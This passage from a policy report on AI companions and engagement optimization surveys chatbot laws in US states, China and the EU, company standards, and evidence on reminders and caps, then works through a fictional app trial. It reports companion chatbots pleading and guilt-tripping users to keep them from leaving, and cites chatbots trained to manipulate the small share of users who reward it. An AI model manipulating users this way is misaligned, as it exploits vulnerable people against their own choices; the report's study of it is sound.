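The act has other gaps. An operator's measures need only "meet or exceed industry standards", which does little to protect users if those standards are low. Because the act requires intent, a developer whose training accidentally produced a chatbot that acts hurt when users say goodbye might escape liability, at least until someone noticed. A company may also keep optimizing minors' engagement as long as it obeys the act's other bans. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that the act does not fully define terms such as "inappropriate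 emotional dependence". Under the signed act, only the attorney general can enforce these rules, although Mondaq's *Connecticut enacts comprehensive AI legislation* reports that users and parents can sue.

New York's newest law doesn't require intent. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, and it also takes effect in January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve features that operators may not offer to anyone under 18. A chatbot may not suggest that it has human emotions, imply a personal relationship with the user, make emotional appeals, or engage in "flattery or sycophancy". It may not use personal matters the user shared more than twelve hours earlier. The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

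If Maria were 16, New York's law would give her strong protection, but it would also forbid a chatbot from telling her a sincere-sounding "I'll miss you", even if it let her leave at once. Nor could a chatbot use what a boy told it on Monday to ask on Tuesday how his exam went. The evidence for these bans is uneven. Kirk and colleagues found that warmer models made adults more attached, but that a model's memory of earlier chats made little difference to most results.

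The law also affects adults, because an operator must first use an approved method to establish that a user is not a minor. Its definition covers general chatbots too, which is sensible given how many people use ChatGPT for company. JCOTS likewise concludes that separating "AI companions" from other chatbots makes little sense for policy, since the same technology and design features create the risks in both.

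By the end of July, JCOTS had counted 16 states with chatbot laws, including Washington, Oregon, Georgia, Idaho and Iowa. Most of the proposals combine notices that the chatbot isn't human with crisis protocols and stricter rules for minors, which can include limits on unpredictable rewards. Congress had passed no chatbot law by August, though the House had approved a bill with three-hour break reminders for minors. Another bill, the GUARD Act, would ban minors from AI companions.

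California considered and abandoned a test based on attachment. An early version of a 2025 bill, AB 1064, would have prohibited companions likely to cause a child "to develop an ongoing emotional attachment". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that year, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Attachment alone would have been a poor test of harm, because children also form harmless attachments to toys and fictional characters.

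### Intent and harm in China and Europe

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on human-like AI services. Providers would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and let them leave without obstruction. They could not design services with the goal of replacing social contact or inducing dependence. They would also have to assess how dependent their users are and intervene in cases of addiction.

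The draft covers adults, so it could apply to Maria's app if officials counted a character's pleading as obstruction. Its duty to assess dependence is closer to the clinical criteria than any of the American rules, but providers would have no well-validated scale to use. A provider that relied on signs such as frequent thoughts about the companion would flag Ana and intervene in a hobby. The provider would also have to monitor intimate conversations closely to find the people it was supposed to help.

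Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm".

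This is the most demanding of the legal tests, and it raises a causal question like the one an experiment with two kinds of goodbye would answer. Maria's case might meet every part except the last, since losing ten minutes a night is hardly significant harm. Daniel's lost job is significant, but a regulator would have to show that a manipulative technique contributed to it. A separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation also requires significant harm, and it doesn't name loneliness among those vulnerabilities.

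European action on addictive design has so far concentrated on social media. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations broke the Digital Services Act. The Commission said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often users opened it. It also thought TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. The act's strictest duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they would not cover a small companion app.

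### What companies aim for and measure

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages responses that could isolate users or foster emotional reliance. Under the spec, the model should support users' connections to other people even if they see ChatGPT as a companion. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI published in October 2025, estimates how often such reliance occurs and defines it as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

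By that definition, about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed potentially heightened attachment. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI developed its definitions with clinicians and warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and measure. For example, if the true rate were 0.05%, a detector that caught every case but wrongly flagged one in a thousand other users would report a rate of about 0.15%. Two thirds of the people it flagged would be false alarms. A detector can also miss many cases, because someone who has stopped seeing friends may never mention it to ChatGPT.

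OpenAI also used automated grading to test its models in difficult conversations about emotional reliance. 97% of an updated GPT-5's replies were graded acceptable, compared with 50% for the earlier version. The score measures the model's replies, not their effects on users, so a company could improve it without reducing the number of people who neglect their friends.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes closest to the idea of reflective preference. It tells Claude not to optimize for engagement or reliance, and treats reliance as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude should be engaging only in the way that "a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing" is. This standard would allow Ana's saga but not Victor's broken bedtimes. However, the constitution doesn't explain how Claude could learn what a user would endorse,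 and the company's published figures don't either. In 2025 it reported that 2.9% of Claude conversations were emotional or personal, which measures use, not harm.

Meta's public safeguards concern young people. JCOTS lists settings that let parents block AI characters and see which topics their teenagers discuss. Meta says its characters avoid harmful discussions of suicide and eating disorders with teens. These rules are compatible with the aim Nie and colleagues describe of increasing the breadth and depth of engagement. Google goes further by preventing its chatbot from simulating intimacy with minors, expressing personal needs to them or acting as their companion.

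Replika restricts its service to adults. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, argued in a 2024 TED talk that companions should promote human flourishing instead of engagement, but De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative farewells in Replika and other apps. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in late 2025. JCOTS doubts that voluntary measures like these are enough, because companies disclose little about how well the measures work and can change them at any time.

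### Whether reminders, caps and bans work

In 2015 the psychologists Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths used data from 1.6 million online gambling sessions to compare two pop-up messages that appeared after 1,000 consecutive slot games. After a plain message, 0.67% of players stopped, compared with 1.39% after a fuller message that included information on how unusual such long play was. That is about one more player stopping for every 139 who saw the fuller message.

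A reminder in a companion app might work better, since users, unlike gamblers, aren't trying to win back lost money. It might work worse if the character greets the user warmly the moment the notice disappears. Companies could easily find out by randomly varying the reminders and checking who leaves and who is glad the next day that they did. SB 243 won't produce this evidence, because the annual reports it requires from July 2027 cover suicide protocols and the number of crisis referrals.

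Reminding people that a chatbot isn't human is a different remedy, and it assumes that they become attached because they forget this. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argued in 2026 that such reminders could hurt isolated people. Many users confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them. A lonely person in distress may feel worse when told that their only listener isn't real.

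Limits that users can easily dismiss seem to do little. According to internal documents that NPR reported on in 2024, TikTok found that its 60-minute prompt for teenagers cut average use from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, limits reduced adults' use by 16%, but the adults had chosen those limits themselves, with some help. Limits are likely to work better when users want them.

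China has imposed the strictest caps on gaming. In 2019 it limited under-18s to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (2023), David Zendle and colleagues analyzed more than seven billion hours of play from 2.4 billion accounts and found no fall in heavy play. An account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week after the rule as before it, a rise below the threshold they had set in advance for a meaningful change.

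The finding is strong evidence that the rule did not greatly change Chinese gaming overall, but weaker evidence about its effect on children, because the data did not include players' ages. If minors held a tenth of the heavy accounts and the rule stopped half of them from playing heavily, heavy play overall would fall by only 5%, and a small increase among adults would hide it. The study also predates the much tighter limits of 2021, which allow minors an hour a day, only on Fridays, weekends and holidays. Still, minors could get around the 2019 rule by borrowing an adult's account, and a teenager could do the same with an AI companion.

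From 2011, South Korea barred under-16s from online games between midnight and six in the morning. In one evaluation, Changjun Lee and colleagues estimated that the curfew added about a minute and a half of sleep a night. The government later abolished it.

Character.AI's decision to limit minors to two hours a day and then end their open-ended chats is the closest thing to a test of a companion ban. According to Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026), young users filled forums with posts expressing panic and grief at losing the only "person" who listened to them. These posts show that the ban hurt some people, at least at first, but not how many it hurt or whether those users were better off three months later.

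To judge whether the chatbot ban helped teenagers, researchers would need to know whether they slept more, saw friends more or moved to another chatbot. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s raises the same problem. Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by January 2026, a month after that ban began, but this figure measures compliance rather than wellbeing.

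### Matching the rules to the evidence

The table sets the main rules and standards beside the evidence that bears on them.

| Rule or standard | Main test | Operative words or requirement | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Time and age | Break reminder for minors "at least every three hours" | Weak: pop-ups stop few gamblers |
| New York's 2025 law | Time | Notice that the user "is not communicating with a human" | Weak: attached users usually know this already |
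| California SB 1119 | Time and age | Time limits for minors | Weak for imposed limits, better for limits people choose |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Age, feature and intent | Manipulation "intended to extend interaction" | Fairly good that such farewells delay leaving, but from single chats with adults |
| New York's 2026 law | Age and feature | No "flattery or sycophancy", claimed emotions or long memory | Mixed: warmth increases attachment in adults, memory makes little difference |
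| China's 2025 draft | Time, feature, intent and dependence | Pause reminder after two hours; unobstructed exit | Weak for the reminder; no well-validated measure of dependence |
| EU AI Act | Feature, intent or effect, and harm | "significant harm" | Depends on the case; an experiment could supply much of it |
| EU case against TikTok | Feature | Infinite scroll, autoplay and similar designs | Thin for any single feature |
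| OpenAI's reliance measure | Signs of attachment and harm | Attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations | Clinicians helped define it, but it relies on what users type |
| Anthropic's constitution | Reflective preference | Reliance that a person would endorse | Experiments on social media show that researchers can measure such preferences |
| Character.AI's restrictions | Age | No open-ended chat for under-18s | Mostly anecdotes |

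These rules all omit some of the most informative criteria. None requires companies to count how many users try and fail to cut down, or to check whether that number rises after a design change. None treats next-day regret, or a widening gap between how much people want a companion and how much they enjoy it, as a criterion. Damage to work, health or relationships appears in OpenAI's definition and could count as significant harm under the AI Act, but no American law in the table makes it a test of overuse.

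Lawmakers' omissions are understandable. An attorney general can see from a transcript that a character begged a child to stay, but would need a survey to measure regret and a user's history to identify failed attempts to cut back. Measuring these could still be useful, even if the results weren't used to decide who is liable. A state could require large operators to survey random samples of users and publish the results for each major version, alongside the crisis figures they already have to report.

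### The case against regulating, and the replies

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed SB 243, arguing that it wasn't clear that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify government intervention, especially for adults. JCOTS largely agrees with this description of the evidence. It finds little evidence that design features cause emotional harm across the population, which it attributes partly to the technology being new.

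JCOTS nevertheless recommends legislation. It argues that governments waited for conclusive science on social media while companies kept the relevant data to themselves and voluntary commitments mostly failed. It quotes the researchers Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias, who observe that companies in many fields have used the difficulty of getting scientific answers to delay accountability.

This reply is a strong argument for making companies disclose their tests, and a good one for rules that impose little burden and that a legislature can reverse, such as a ban on guilt-inducing goodbyes. It does less to justify banning minors from companions, and such a ban could do harm of its own. JCOTS itself proposes reviewing the data after a year and adjusting the law.

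Free expression is a harder problem in the United States. Courts apply strict scrutiny to rules that depend on the content of speech, so the government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that SB 243's original clause on rewards and engagement would fail this test. Connecticut's and New York's lists could fail it too, because an official has to read a companion's words to decide whether it flattered someone or simulated guilt. JCOTS notes that people still dispute whether a chatbot's output counts as speech, and that users may have a right to receive it either way.

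Lawmakers can reduce this risk by regulating how the product works instead of its content. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of California's law on addictive social media feeds stand but blocked a rule about displaying "like" counts because that rule depended on content. JCOTS recommends design rules for all users, including a way to leave without manipulative obstacles and a summary of time spent after each session.

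A character's hurt reply to a goodbye influences the user through its words, which makes it difficult to regulate. An exit button wouldn't stop Maria's character from pleading before she pressed it. A state could instead require the app to end the chat without another message once a user says goodbye, unless the user has chosen otherwise. That rule should be easier to defend in court because it would block kind replies as well as cruel ones, though some users would lose a pleasant ending.

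Vague wording makes the free-speech problem worse. In the ABC News report, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum questions "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" under New York's new law. A cautious company might make its chatbot cold toward every teenager to avoid a penalty. New York's attorney general can issue regulations under the law, and including examples of permitted replies in them would help.

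The objection that deserves most weight concerns people with little other support. The commentary in Psychiatric Times lists possible benefits for isolated and homebound people, and for people with autism or social anxiety who want to practice conversation. The Business Council of New York State warned that the state's bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The warning overstates the bill, which prohibits features, not access, but a company could decide that serving minors is no longer worth the risk.

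Supporters of regulation can reply that immediate comfort may not last. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warm models were no better than cold ones for people's emotional health after a month. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, argued in support of SB 243 that companions appeal most to people with unmet needs and may harm them most. But the trial studied ordinary adults, and its average result could hide a benefit to a teenager who has nobody else to talk to.

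An isolated teenager loses almost no support when a rule forbids her companion character to plead with her to stay, but she may lose her only confidant if her account is closed. For adults, JCOTS suggests keeping intimate features off by default and letting any adult turn them on. If a company or a state does end minors' access, it should give them notice, reduce their time gradually and help them find a person to talk to, because grief at the loss is foreseeable.

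## Reaching a verdict in a worked case

An evaluator may get mixed results. Users of a new version might regret more of their chats but enjoy them just as much and sleep just as well. The evaluator should write down rules for combining such results before seeing any. If there are nine independent measures and each has a 5% chance of looking worse by luck, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. An evaluator who chose the decisive measure after seeing the results could therefore easily condemn a harmless product.

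### Combining the tests

The evaluator should work through five steps:

1. Before the test, decide how large a difference matters on each measure and which groups of users need separate results.
2. Check the company's records to see whether it chose or kept the version because people used it more.
3. Test whether people use the product against their reflective preferences. The main evidence is repeated failure to cut down, next-day regret and demand for self-set limits. At least two of these should get worse, because any one of them can mislead.
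4. Look for lasting damage to sleep, work, study, health or relationships.
5. Test whether the design is the cause, preferably by assigning versions at random and changing one feature at a time.

The answers lead to one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Does use go against users' choices? | Is there lasting damage? | Is the design the cause? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use that people value | No | No | Makes no difference | Leave it alone |
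| A personal problem the design did not cause | Yes, for some users | Yes, for some users | No | Offer those users help |
| A design that overrides choice without clinical harm | Yes | No | Yes | Remove the feature or let users opt in |
| Harmful optimization | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the company chose it to raise use | Remove the feature and stop choosing versions this way |

A verdict of harmful optimization therefore requires a positive finding at every step from 2 to 5. If a design causes the same harm but the company never chose it to increase engagement, the product is defective and still needs fixing, but engagement optimization didn't cause the harm.

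A design might also harm people who regret nothing, such as a user who loses two hours of sleep a night but says the chats are worth it. A reflective preference has to be informed, so the evaluator should tell such users what the test found about sleep and ask them again after a break. If they change their minds, the design was overriding their choices. If they don't, the company should warn new users and let them decide.

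### Evidence that only adds weight

If users want a companion more without liking it more, that supports a finding that they can't stop, but it can't replace that finding. Clinicians treat craving similarly under the ICD-11. Musetti and colleagues explain that urges to play are supplementary to the required criteria for gaming disorder. Withdrawal symptoms and users' statements that they are addicted are also only supporting evidence.

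A companion's messages also suggest which feature to test, but not how users respond to it. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that claimed to need them and made their love depend on how much the participants invested in the relationship.

Signs of attachment are far more common than signs of harm. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 114 conversations that 110 adults donated from Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. It found at least one sign of emotional overreliance, such as treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, in 63.2% of conversations, and signs of harm in 10.5%. Even if every harmful conversation also contained a sign of overreliance, five out of six conversations with such a sign would show no harm. Some of the harm also had sources other than the chatbot. One man was heartbroken because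 his wife had cheated on him, and the chatbot made things worse by asking his name.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could detect these signs automatically. The models did well enough on 12 of the 14 behaviors but failed to detect compulsive returning, the one closest to impaired control. An evaluator relying on such models could therefore identify affection in the chats but miss users who can't stop returning.

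### What to ignore

The number of hours by itself, frequent thoughts about the companion and other people's disapproval should not influence the verdict. If they did, all three would count against Ana, who is glad to spend four hours a day on her saga.

In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) asked 114 adults why they used AI and measured their problematic use a year later. People who used AI more often reported more problems, but what they used it for mattered more. Using AI to manage feelings and overcome difficulties accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and later problems, while frequency of use accounted for 22%.

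This doesn't make emotional use a sign of harm. Suh and colleagues based their scale for problematic use on one that includes a question about turning to a chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety, so some of the link may come from the questions themselves. They also left out the original scale's question about failed attempts to cut down, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. Frequency and emotional use can help the evaluator decide whom to question, but neither is enough to reach a verdict.

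### An invented app with two versions

Hearthside is a fictional companion app, and all its figures are invented. In version A, the character says goodnight and the chat ends. In version B, the character hints at something it hasn't told the user yet. The company randomly gives each version to 20,000 new adult users for six months and offers everyone a daily limit. Its written plan is to release version B if people chat longer with it.

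The evaluator decides in advance that an increase of 1 percentage point in repeated failure to cut down would matter, as would 5 points in regret or in the use of limits, and 0.2 points in either kind of lasting damage. Lasting sleep loss means sleeping at least an hour less per night than before joining, at both three and six months, and having trouble with work, studies or health as a result. Lasting loss of contact means seeing friends and family less than half as often as before joining, again at both times, and wanting to see them more.

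| Measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Average time with the companion per day | 40 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Users who tried to cut down | 20% | 24% |
| Users who repeatedly failed to cut down | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Chats that users wished the next day had been shorter | 12% | 21% |
| Users who set a limit and still keep it | 15% | 26% |
| Liking: enjoyment of chats (0–100) | 71 | 70 |
| Wanting: unwanted urge to chat at other times (0–100) | 22 | 29 |
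| Users with lasting sleep loss | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Users with lasting loss of social contact | 1.0% | 1.3% |

The verdict on version B is harmful optimization. The company planned to choose it because it made chats longer. Failed attempts, regret, the use of limits and both kinds of damage all rose by more than the evaluator's thresholds. Because the company assigned the versions at random and changed only the goodbye, the hint very probably caused these increases.

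Among people who tried to cut down, 30% failed repeatedly with version B, compared with 20% with version A, so the extra failures aren't explained by more people trying with version B. Wanting also rose by 7 points while liking fell by 1, which supports the verdict. The verdict does not rely on the 35% increase in time spent.

If version B's rates of lasting sleep loss and lasting loss of contact were instead 1.5% and 1.0%, the same as version A's, the evaluator could no longer say that version B damages users' lives. It would then be a design that overrides choice without clinical harm. Users would still stay longer than they want to, regret it and struggle to cut down, so the company should remove the hint or turn it on only for people who ask for it.

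The test shows that version B is worse than version A, but not that version A is harmless. With version A, 300 of the 20,000 users (1.5%) had lasting sleep loss. To find out whether the app caused it, the company could make another random group wait six months for access. If 1.5% of that group lost as much sleep over the same period, version A probably didn't cause the problem on average. Users who lost sleep may still need help, as Daniel does. Some of the heaviest users of either version will be like Ana, with few regrets and no damage.

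### Why products should face a lower threshold

The threshold for judging a product harmful should be lower than the threshold for diagnosing a person, because the consequences of being wrong differ. A product can fail without making anyone ill, and the evaluator can act on weaker evidence.

Let *p* be the probability that a design is harmful, *L* the loss from leaving a harmful design in place, and *C* the loss from acting against a harmless one. Acting is better on average when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when:

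*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose that users lose 1 unit of enjoyment if a harmless hint is removed and 9 if a harmful one stays. The evaluator should then act once the probability of harm exceeds 10%. It would make sense to suspend the hint after three months of worrying results, before the trial was complete. By contrast, a mistaken diagnosis can bring stigma and unnecessary treatment. If that is as bad as missing a real disorder, a clinician should be more than 50% sure before diagnosing one. The lower threshold for products depends on the remedy being mild. Closing the whole app would make *C* much larger, so the evaluator would need far stronger evidence.

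Gambling policy already separates these judgments. *The Development of Empirically Derived Australian Low-Risk Gambling Limits* contrasts gambling disorder, which involves substantial impairment, with public health approaches that place gambling problems on a continuum of risk and count harm that falls well short of a disorder.

### Small risks among ten million users

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose gave the best-known reason for acting on small risks, which is that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk. In figures he used, mothers under 30 were the least likely to have a baby with Down's syndrome, but because they had 78% of all babies, they had about half of those with the condition.

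If ten million people used version B of Hearthside instead of version A, the original difference of 0.6 percentage points would mean 60,000 more people with lasting sleep loss. Given sampling error, the plausible range is 34,000 to 86,000. Each user's extra risk would be only about 1 in 167.

Now suppose that 2% of users are especially vulnerable, and that the hint raises their risk by 6 percentage points and everyone else's by 0.49. The 200,000 vulnerable users would account for 12,000 of the extra cases, and the other 9.8 million users for 48,000. A company that protected only the vulnerable users would leave four fifths of the harm in place.

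Changing a product can affect every user without anyone having to decide who is ill. After Norway banned gambling machines from accepting banknotes in 2006, light, intermediate and heavy gamblers among young people all gambled less often, according to *Gambling consumption and harm*.

Rose's argument works only if the cases are worth counting. *National burden of gambling in Japan* found that gamblers at no or low risk made up more than 60% of the people who experienced harm. But the most common harms included having less money to spend, which happens to anyone who pays for a hobby. Delfabbro and King, psychologists quoted in *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement*, therefore insist on a meaningful threshold for harm. Severity matters too. The review *Is there a health inequality in gambling related harms?* found that the worst harm occurred most often among problem gamblers,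 even though lower-risk gamblers had more harm in total.

The same caution applies to real results on companions. For warm chatbots, Kirk and colleagues put the number needed to harm at 23, which among ten million users would mean about 435,000 more people with the dependency profile. But people can fit that profile without loss of control or damage, so the figure doesn't measure how many were harmed. For Hearthside, the evaluator counts only sleep loss that lasts and causes trouble.

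### False alarms and lost companions

A measure that covers everyone exposes them all to any side effects, though each person has only a small chance of benefiting. Rose acknowledged this, and *Combating Disease Mongering* argues that later enthusiasts forgot the warning. If the verdict on Hearthside is a false alarm, ten million people lose a goodbye that some of them enjoyed. Letting users turn the hint back on would reduce that loss.

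False alarms about individuals can do more damage. Suppose the company tries to find its 200,000 vulnerable users with a questionnaire that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It would correctly flag 180,000 of them but also wrongly flag 980,000 other people. Turning off the hint for everyone flagged would do little harm, but closing their accounts would take a companion away from nearly a million people who were not especially vulnerable.

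That loss can be serious. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found that Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about. They expected to mourn only a loved pet more. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled 30 cases in which companies closed, restricted or changed companions, half of them for safety or regulatory reasons. For 19 of these, they analyzed Reddit posts and comments from before and after the change. At the time of the change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1% and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%, although the margin of error for the second figure includes zero.

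These are modest shifts in what people wrote. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 1.1% would have done so afterward. The study by Do and colleagues also left out most changes that users hadn't visibly objected to, so routine updates probably have smaller effects. But suicidal expression rose more when a change removed something that sustained the relationship, and loneliness rose more when the company gave users no practical help, such as a way to export their chats.

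The choice of remedy therefore matters as much as the verdict. Removing Hearthside's hint would prevent the 60,000 extra cases and keep the character, its memory and its past chats. Closing the app would also prevent them, but if it left more than 0.6% of users in comparable distress, it would do more harm than the hint did.

### A vulnerable minority behind a harmless average

The 0.6-point average for Hearthside could also result from a very different pattern. If the hint raised the risk by 30 points among the vulnerable 2% and not at all among everyone else, there would again be 60,000 extra cases. Protecting the vulnerable users would then prevent every extra case. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* makes the general point that focusing on people at high risk can be more efficient when most cases occur among them.

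The evaluator could miss a smaller effect. Suppose the hint raises the share of vulnerable users with lasting sleep loss from 10% to 18% and harms nobody else. The share among all users would rise by only 0.16 percentage points, which is below the evaluator's threshold and too small for the trial to detect reliably. Yet in an app with ten million users, the hint would harm 16,000 people. The evaluator could probably detect the effect by comparing only the vulnerable users, about 400 in each group, because an 8-point rise among them is more than three times its standard error.

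This is why the evaluator has to name the groups before the test, based on traits people had before they joined, such as severe loneliness, depression or past trouble controlling similar behavior. The product should fail if it fails for any of these groups. Checking many groups produces false alarms, so the evaluator should keep the list short and repeat the test if a result is surprising.

The danger is realistic. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots that learned to manipulate the 2% of simulated users who rewarded manipulation and behaved well with everyone else. In *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, nearly 44% of vulnerable users had lower and less stable emotional states during and after use. Mildly distressed users felt better mainly on the day they chatted and then got worse. The companions may not have caused these changes, but an evaluator who surveyed people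 only on the day of a chat would miss the later decline.

Some groups are too small for an ordinary A/B test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites data suggesting that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, about 490,000 people, show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. At that rate, 20,000 users would include only about 14 such people. Companies should not deliberately test a feature like Hearthside's hint on people in crisis. They should turn the hint off when they detect signs of a crisis, and have clinicians review serious incidents individually.

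### Verdicts for minors

A good result among adults doesn't show that a product is safe for minors, so the evaluator should report minors' results separately. If minors don't regret their use or ask for limits, that should not count in the company's favor. Their sleep, schoolwork and friendships deserve more weight, and parents or teachers can provide some of that information.

The threshold for acting should also be lower for children. *Assessment of Hazardous Gaming in children* notes that the earlier people start using drugs harmfully, the more likely they are to develop an addiction later, and argues for identifying hazardous gaming before it becomes a disorder. Nobody knows whether early harmful use of AI companions carries the same risk, but waiting for proof could harm a child more than an adult.

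Under the revised figures for Hearthside, which include more regret and failed attempts but no lasting damage, an adult could reasonably choose to keep the hint. For a 15-year-old, the company should leave the hint out unless it has good evidence that the hint is safe, and it should not gather that evidence by testing on children a feature that adults already regret. This burden of proof should apply only to features that prolong or increase use. If it applied to every friendly reply, no company could offer minors a companion, and some minors would lose support they value.

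A lower threshold for removing a feature does not justify a lower threshold for closing accounts. Do and colleagues included Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s among the cases they compiled. They found no reliable sign that changes affecting minors and other vulnerable groups caused more distress than other changes, but they had too few cases to rule that out. Until better evidence exists, the evaluator should recommend removing the hint and letting teenagers keep the companion, unless the companion itself is causing the harm.
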